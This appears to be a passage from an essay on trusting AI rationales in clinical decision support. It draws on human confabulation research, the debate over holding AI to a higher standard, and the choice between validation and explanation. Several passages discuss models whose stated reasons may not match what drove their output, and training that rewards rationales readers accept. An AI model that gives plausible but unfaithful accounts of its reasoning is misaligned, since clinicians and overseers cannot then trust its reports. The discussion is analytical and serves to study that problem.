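People also give reasons that may not match how they decided. Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to judge which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have influenced them, virtually all denied it.

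In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", which were expected to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

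Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people who explain their behaviour often do not observe its causes, and instead report causes they judge plausible. The best evidence for this is a study in which students read an extract from a novel, some with a passage removed. The passages tested made no measurable difference to the extract's emotional impact. Most students who had read them believed they had increased it, and students who had not read them predicted almost exactly the same effect. If people who had the experience give the same account as people who are guessing, both groups are probably judging what is plausible. On this view, people are right about their reasons when the true cause happens to be a plausible one.

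That description also fits AI rationales well, and it suggests that we should worry when the real influence on a decision wouldn't sound like a plausible reason for it. For example, a person or an AI reporting reasons based on plausibility would cite a normal troponin to explain a discharge and leave out a nurse's passing remark, even if the remark had influenced the decision.

Ericsson and Simon disputed Nisbett and Wilson's gloomy view of introspection. They had more faith in what people say aloud while working on a problem than in what they say afterwards about why they did something. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats the dispute as typical of how polarised the subject had become.

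*Choice blindness* experiments test individuals more directly. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it, but for three of those pairs he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers included everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed.

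Most people explained a choice they had not made. Some praised features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Three raters scored the explanations for confidence, detail and emotion without knowing which ones followed a swap, and found no difference between those and explanations of real choices. Reviewers who had only the text would have had little basis for telling them apart. A few explanations did reveal the swap by mentioning a feature of the face the person had originally chosen.

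In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) repeated the swap with jam and tea in a shop. Tasters noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jam changed from cinnamon-apple to bitter grapefruit. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, the effect persists when researchers account for attention, engagement with the task and social pressure.

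Choosing a jam is very different from making a decision in cardiology. The stakes in these experiments were low, and most participants had no prior reasons for their choices that they could have forgotten. A doctor who kept a patient in the hospital because of a raised troponin would surely notice if someone handed her the file of a patient she had sent home. The experiments show that a person can give a confident, detailed and sincere explanation that can't be true, but they don't show that people are wrong when they explain choices they really made.

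People's stated reasons partly make up for this by affecting what they do next. In one choice-blindness study, participants who chose again between the same faces tended to pick the one they had defended, not the one they had first chosen. Strandberg and colleagues led people to believe that they had taken the opposite side on a political question. Many didn't notice and argued for their supposed view, and the shift in their views persisted a week later, especially among those who had given reasons. Some philosophers conclude that stating a reason is partly a way of committing to it. A recruiter who rejects one applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone with less can expect her colleagues to object. Her stated reason may therefore predict her later decisions fairly well, even if it was false when she first gave it. A language model's rationale has no such effect on its next case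 unless someone builds one in.

### Whether AI should meet a higher standard than people

If doctors and judges cannot reliably report what influenced their decisions, it may seem unfair to demand that an AI system do so. Zerilli and colleagues argue that people apply a double standard, holding automated decisions to an unrealistically high bar, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues hold a similar view. They think people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

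Zerilli and colleagues argue that AI systems should explain their decisions at least as much as people do, and in comparable terms. People explain their decisions through beliefs and aims, and judges are not expected to describe the activity of their neurons. An AI system should likewise explain which factors counted for and against a decision, or what would have had to be different to change it. For example, a car insurer might tell a customer that he would have qualified for the cheapest rate if he had done no more than 10% of his driving at night. Zerilli and colleagues think the transparency required should depend on the stakes, regardless of whether a person or a machine decides, but they allow a stricter standard for AI if it becomes far more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

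In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues from science that any conclusion drawn by induction might be wrong, even when only humans are involved, so requiring full transparency before trusting an AI system's output may be asking too much.

The charge is fair against anyone who treats human rationales as the gold standard. The line the doctor signs in the patient's file deserves some of the same suspicion as the assistant's three reasons. The charge works less well as a defence of AI rationales, because weakness in one kind of evidence does not strengthen another. A hospital could respond to Nisbett and Wilson by asking for better checks on both.

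Defenders of a double standard instead point to the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. An algorithm that adjusted the aircraft's angle received a false signal from a faulty sensor and pushed the nose down. Its behaviour made sense in terms of beliefs and aims, since it "believed" that the nose was too high and acted to correct it. But that explanation leaves out the most important fact, that the design relied so heavily on one sensor. Engineers could examine and change that design, which nobody can yet do with a pilot's brain. People also choose how algorithms work, so they bear more responsibility for what algorithms do than for what other people decide.

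The argument is persuasive for systems whose design people can understand. Large language models are a harder case, because engineers can inspect every parameter but cannot say what most of them do. The defenders have a second argument that fits these models better. A neural network may rely on some features that people have no words for, so any explanation in terms of beliefs and aims can only approximate how the network works, and nobody can check how good the approximation is.

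Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that AI may be as transparent as people are but still wants a higher standard for it, because the hidden processes differ. Human brains evolved slowly and in similar environments, so their hidden processes are stable and much alike from one person to the next. AI systems change fast, learn from very different data and serve different goals. They may invent new forms of discrimination and new ways to conceal them. Hill denies that this is a double standard, because a new kind of human whose hidden processes were as varied and unpredictable as an AI's would deserve the same distrust.

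Hill also describes human opacity as comparatively safe, which seems generous given how much harm people have done for reasons they could not or would not state. The point about stability is better. Doctors have misjudged anxious patients before, and hospitals have second opinions and protocols partly because they know how doctors go wrong. Hospitals know much less about how an assistant goes wrong, and what they learn may stop being true when the supplier updates the assistant.

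Barez and colleagues give three replies to the charge of a double standard. One is that, in critical fields, people can check a person's account against documents, licences and other direct evidence, while chains of thought often go unchecked. This is true of how people use AI today, but it could change. A hospital could cross-examine its AI assistant much more thoroughly than it could a doctor, by running the same case a hundred times with one detail changed. The reply is a good reason to run such tests, but only weak support for the view that models are inherently less accountable.

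Another reply is that people are not normally trained in ways that separate what they think from what they say, whereas developers can train a model in ways that have this effect, deliberately or by accident. This seems the most important of the three replies, because such training can directly affect how often a rationale passes review when the process behind it is unsound. Officials do get some practice of this kind when they learn to write decisions that will survive an appeal, and the reason given for the census question is an extreme example. But they do not rewrite their reasons millions of times under a system that rewards whatever readers accept.

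Barez and colleagues also argue that inspecting people's thoughts at will, for example with a lie detector, is legally and morally wrong, while nothing forbids inspecting a model's activations. Matching a rationale to the computation behind it is therefore a feasible technical goal for models but not for people. That goal is still distant, especially for a hospital that rents its AI assistant.

An engineer with the log and the same model version can already do a cruder check by deleting the nurse's remark from the file and rerunning the assistant, as many times as she likes, to see whether its decision changes. Nobody can do this with the doctor, who would still remember the remark. The hospital therefore has less excuse for taking the assistant's reasons on trust than for taking the doctor's.

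## Whether tested accuracy can take the place of explanation

A hospital that does not want to take the assistant's reasons on trust could ignore them and rely on *validation*, which means measuring how often a system is right, and for whom, on cases like those it will be used for. Suppose the screen showed only the word "discharge", but a large study had found the assistant's advice right for 95% of patients with chest pain. Several philosophers and doctors think such evidence could justify relying on the advice without any explanation.

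### The comparison with drugs

The philosopher Alex John London made this case in 2019. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls the position *reliabilism* and criticises it. London's main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Medicine often does not know why a treatment works.
2. Doctors are still justified in using the treatment if careful trials show that it helps patients.
3. An opaque AI system resembles such a treatment in the ways that matter.
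4. So doctors are justified in using an opaque AI system if careful trials show that it helps patients.

Doctors use many treatments that no one can explain. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century without knowing why it works. A convincing explanation can also be wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that they were wrong.

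London also warns that a preference for explainable systems will harm patients if those systems are less accurate. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, put the point mathematically. The explainable algorithms for a task are a subset of all the algorithms for it, so

best accuracy among explainable algorithms ≤ best accuracy among all algorithms

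Interpretable models sometimes match complex ones in accuracy, so choosing an explainable model may not mean accepting a less accurate one. A hospital can also choose only among the few products on sale.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion because they doubt that explanation methods can support decisions about individual patients. A heat map, for example, shows which regions of an image influenced a model's output but not which features in those regions mattered, and clinicians tend to assume that the model used the features they would have used. Ghassemi and colleagues want doctors to treat such systems as black boxes and to rely on thorough testing across diverse populations. They wrote before hospitals had assistants that generate reasons for their own answers, but the tests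 of medical rationales give similar grounds for doubt.

### Trusting a result and acting on it

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) list four things that would make an opaque system reliable: developers have checked its results against known answers and experimental data, the results do not merely reflect a quirk of the model, the system has a record of successes and failures in use, and experts have assessed it.

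They also argue that explanation cannot be the foundation of trust. If a second program describes how the first one works, the reader needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. Summaries of a hidden chain of thought raise the same problem. The solution is to test the description, as hint and ablation tests do, so trust in an explanation also depends partly on measured performance.

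Grote finds these conditions too vague to use, because they set no minimum for accuracy or robustness. The formal definition requires only that a reliable system do better than an unreliable one, so a slight improvement on a poor predecessor might qualify.

Durán and Jongsma think that doctors still have to decide what to do when an algorithm is reliable. In their example, an algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Doctors who trust the prediction can still disagree about treatment. Some would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects. Similarly, if the assistant reliably estimated a patient's risk of a heart attack at 2%, someone would still have to decide whether that was low enough to send her home.

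### Accurate answers to the wrong question

A system can also be accurate about something other than what the hospital needs to know. One model predicted which patients with pneumonia would die, and rated those with asthma at lower risk than average. Hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. Blackman and Veerapen quote both sides of the dispute over this case. Supporters of explanation cite the rating as an error that people could catch by seeing what a model relies on. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who receive standard care, which for those with asthma included intensive care. The mistake would be to use the model to decide who needs intensive care, because nobody had validated it for that decision.

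London is right about the mistake, but an ordinary accuracy test would not have caught it. A researcher who compared the predictions with past deaths would have found the model accurate for asthma patients too. A hospital relying on results alone could have discovered the danger only by using the model to keep some asthma patients out of intensive care and counting the deaths. Anyone who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk could have warned of the danger before then.

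In *Beyond Explainability*, Hackstadt describes a related fault in a commercial model for predicting sepsis. The model relied on signs that the clinician already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test, so its predictions could be right without telling the clinician anything new.

### A weakness affecting one patient in twenty

An overall figure can hide a group that the system serves badly. In this invented example, the assistant advises on 10,000 patients and is right for 95% of them. Five per cent of the patients speak through an interpreter, and the notes on their pain are short. For them the assistant is right only 70% of the time. Its accuracy for everyone else, x, follows from

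0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × x = 0.95

which gives x ≈ 0.963.

| Group | Patients | Right advice | Wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an interpreter | 500 | 350 | 150 | 70% |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 9,150 | 350 | 96.3% |
| All patients | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |

Patients with an interpreter are 5% of the total but receive 30% of the wrong advice. If the study reports their results separately, the hospital can see this and stop using the assistant for them, even if nobody knows why it does badly. But the study has to be large enough to reveal the problem. With 200 patients, it would include about ten who needed an interpreter, and there is a 15% chance that the assistant would be right for at least nine of them. The study should also report different kinds of error separately, because a missed heart attack is far worse than an unnecessary night in hospital.

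Now suppose the hospital does not record who used an interpreter, so nobody can measure the assistant's accuracy for those patients. The clinician still sees reasons such as a normal ECG, a normal troponin and a low risk score. All of these may be true even when the advice is wrong, and they do not show that the assistant is less accurate for this group.

A rationale helps here only if it happens to mention the weak point, for example "the patient does not report crushing pain". A clinician who had watched the interpreter struggle might then ask the patient again. Suppose this happens in one in ten of the 150 wrong cases. Fifteen clinicians would each correct one patient's advice, perhaps without learning that anyone else had seen the same problem. If they all reported it to the patient safety office, someone could notice the pattern, start recording when interpreters are used, and measure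 accuracy for those patients. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explanation methods against their critics, partly by arguing that users who can check the reasons for single predictions may find faults that affect many patients, as could happen here.

Even separate results describe a group, and Grote objects that good average performance does not guarantee a right answer in a particular case. The same is true of drugs and doctors, and a rationale does not guarantee a right answer either. The objection is stronger when the clinician knows something the assistant was not told, such as that the pain began an hour before the blood test.

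### New hospitals and new equipment

The comparison with drugs is weakest when a system moves to a new place. Grote notes that researchers often expect the results of a drug trial to carry over to ordinary practice if the participants were representative. But an AI system may fail at another hospital in the same city because staff there label data differently or use other cameras. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images it could not grade.

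Blackman and Veerapen reply that such failures reflect the quality of the system and its training data, which developers can reveal by disclosing how they built and tested the system. They add that a system that explains its outputs may perform just as poorly in new settings. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) supports this point, finding that people often turn to post hoc explanations to restore confidence when performance is unstable, although the explanations can be unstable too.

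This is a good reason to doubt that a rationale beside each recommendation would solve the problem, but it does not show that accuracy figures are enough. Grote cites a study of models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of them relied on text printed on the image or on the position of the patient's shoulders. The researchers discovered this by examining what the models used, which is better than waiting for the models to fail at a hospital with different X-ray machines.

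A hospital can also test the system on its own patients first. *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* (Gerdes, 2024) recommends pilot phases in which staff assess the system's advice without acting on it.

### When to overrule the system

Suppose the clinician thinks the patient should stay, but the assistant recommends discharge. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, describe the dilemma that an opaque system creates. She can keep to her own view and go against a system that is right more often than she is, or defer to it and act against her own judgment without knowing what was wrong with it.

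Validation can help her more than this suggests. Suppose she is right for 85% of patients, with or without an interpreter, and her errors are independent of the assistant's. There are only two options, so when they disagree, one of them is right. Going by the assistant's overall accuracy,

P(assistant right, given disagreement) = (0.95 × 0.15) / (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85) ≈ 0.77

so she should usually defer. For a patient with an interpreter, the assistant's accuracy is 0.70 and the same calculation gives 0.29, so she should usually keep to her own view. A hospital that had measured the group could give her this rule without explaining a single recommendation. It would do better still to count who was right in actual disagreements, because doctors and assistants probably find some of the same cases hard.

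Sometimes a clinician only needs to know what a system was built to do. Gerdes describes an opaque algorithm at a Danish hospital that scores arthritis of the knee. Patients without arthritis get an MRI scan at once, and the others go to a further consultation. The algorithm follows the national guidelines but does not allow for exceptions, such as a patient with arthritis who has also broken a leg. A radiologist who knows this can overrule it in such cases. Gerdes thinks neither the radiologist nor the patient needs an explanation of each output here, because the stakes are low.

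But if the clinician always deferred because of the overall figure, she would be wrong in 23% of disagreements, and she could not tell which ones from the validation results. The assistant's reason might help her spot an error, as when it cites a normal troponin and she knows that the blood test was done too early.

### Arguing with a model's reasons

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu call this kind of exchange *critical engagement*. The practitioner examines why a model made its recommendation, weighs those reasons against her own, and decides whether to change her mind. In their example, a doctor favours one treatment and a model recommends another. She sees that the model used the patient's ethnicity, looks into why, and learns of a genetic disposition she had overlooked. She changes the treatment and will know about the disposition next time. If she had deferred to an opaque model, this patient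 would have received the same treatment, but she would not have learned about the disposition.

Researchers can learn in this way too. In one study the paper cites, a model's explanation linked creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, to the outcomes of some patients with cardiac arrest. The finding led to a new score for deciding whom to treat with a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs. *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare* (2023) describes a related argument by Pierce and colleagues, who consider accuracy sufficient for treating the current patient and think the best reason to demand explanations is to improve care for future patients.

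There is little evidence that clinicians improve. Grote mentions a study in which heat maps taught medical students to look at cues they would otherwise have missed, but the study did not establish whether the students would make fewer errors. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu rely mostly on hypothetical cases, and they conclude only that critical engagement gives hospitals one reason to prefer transparent systems, and that greater accuracy could outweigh it. They also accept that such engagement takes time, which emergency staff often lack.

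It also requires explanations that closely match how the model works. The paper compares a language model that writes justifications for another system's decisions to a skilled rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend everything she does. The chest-pain assistant's three reasons may be justifications of this kind. A clinician who argues with them could still learn some medicine, but she might not learn what the assistant relied on.

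### Consent and the chance to object

In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) accepts that validation gives a doctor good reason to think a system is right, but argues that this is not enough for decisions doctors and patients make together. In an example from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks treatments for a patient with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate and what side effects to expect, but not why this treatment is likely to work better than the others. Holm adds that doctors have to combine the output with other evidence and the patient's values, and that they need to understand the evidence they use because they are responsible for the result.

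Blackman and Veerapen reply that consent has never required this much. Patients agree to treatment for idiopathic illnesses, whose cause nobody knows, and for illnesses that doctors diagnose only by ruling out the alternatives. They also reviewed 34 papers and concluded that many arguments for explanation depend on confusing unexplainable AI with automated decisions, or on assuming that the doctor relies on the AI alone. A doctor who uses the output as one piece of evidence can still explain her own decision. They argue that a doctor with nothing else to go on could not assess the system's explanation anyway.

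They are right to separate opacity from automation. The patient with breast cancer would probably learn more from the expected survival and side effects of each treatment than from the features used to rank them, and an opaque system could supply those figures if researchers had validated them. But they overlook two cases in their last step. A doctor with no view of her own could still notice that the system's explanation refers to a tumour on the wrong side, and a doctor who signs within seconds has no reasoning of her own to explain.

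People may need more information to object to a decision than to consent to one. *"Just" accuracy?* (2022) argues that procedural fairness requires explanation when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources. Suppose two patients need the last bed in intensive care, and a system recommends giving it to the one with the better predicted survival. Even if validation shows that such predictions are usually right, the other patient's family won't learn from it that his disability counted against him, which they might want to challenge.

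Other objections do not depend on the reasons for an output. Gerdes discusses a proposed right to contest AI diagnoses, under which patients could ask about their data, the risk of bias, the system's accuracy and its part in the decision. Validation results and good records could be enough to answer most of those questions.

Gerdes would combine validation with explanations that are useful in the circumstances but need not be complete. Cinà and colleagues also call the choice between the two a false dichotomy. A hospital can test the explanations too, by giving some doctors only the AI's advice and others the advice with reasons, then comparing their patients' outcomes. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* claims that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI systems more accurate together. Such a trial would show whether that is true of a particular assistant.

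### Which version earned the result

A validation study supports a decision only with the help of a premise that the study itself cannot supply:

1. Version V was right for 95% of patients like this one.
2. Version V gave this advice.
3. So, without further information, the advice had a 95% chance of being right.

The hospital needs records to show that version V gave the advice, because a supplier can change a language model overnight and the hospital can change the assistant's instructions. Doctors rarely have this worry with a drug such as lithium, which is the same substance every year.

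Suppose the supplier introduces an update gradually. Of the next 10,000 patients, 6,000 get advice from the tested version and 4,000 from a new one that is right only 88% of the time. The tested version makes 300 errors and the new one makes 480, so overall accuracy falls from 95% to 92.2%. If the log records which version made each recommendation, the hospital can see that the tested version performs as well as before and withdraw the new one. Without that record, staff may look for the cause among the patients or in how nurses write their notes.

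*Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2026) defines accountability as the degree to which every decision is traceable to a specific model version. The record should also identify the rest of the configuration, but Azarang found no software platform that fully does this by default. This gap matters most to people who want to rely on tested accuracy alone. A clinician who trusts advice because of the system's track record has to know which version was tested, whereas one who checks the reasons for the advice can check them again after an update.

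The hospital does not have to repeat the whole study after every change. It could keep 1,000 of the validation cases, including many from patients who needed an interpreter, and run them through each new configuration before release. Doctors would then review any cases where the advice changed. The hospital would have to add recent cases regularly, because the old ones would gradually stop resembling its current patients.

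If the safety investigator finds that the chest-pain patient's advice came from an untested update, the hospital cannot cite the 95% figure to defend relying on that advice.
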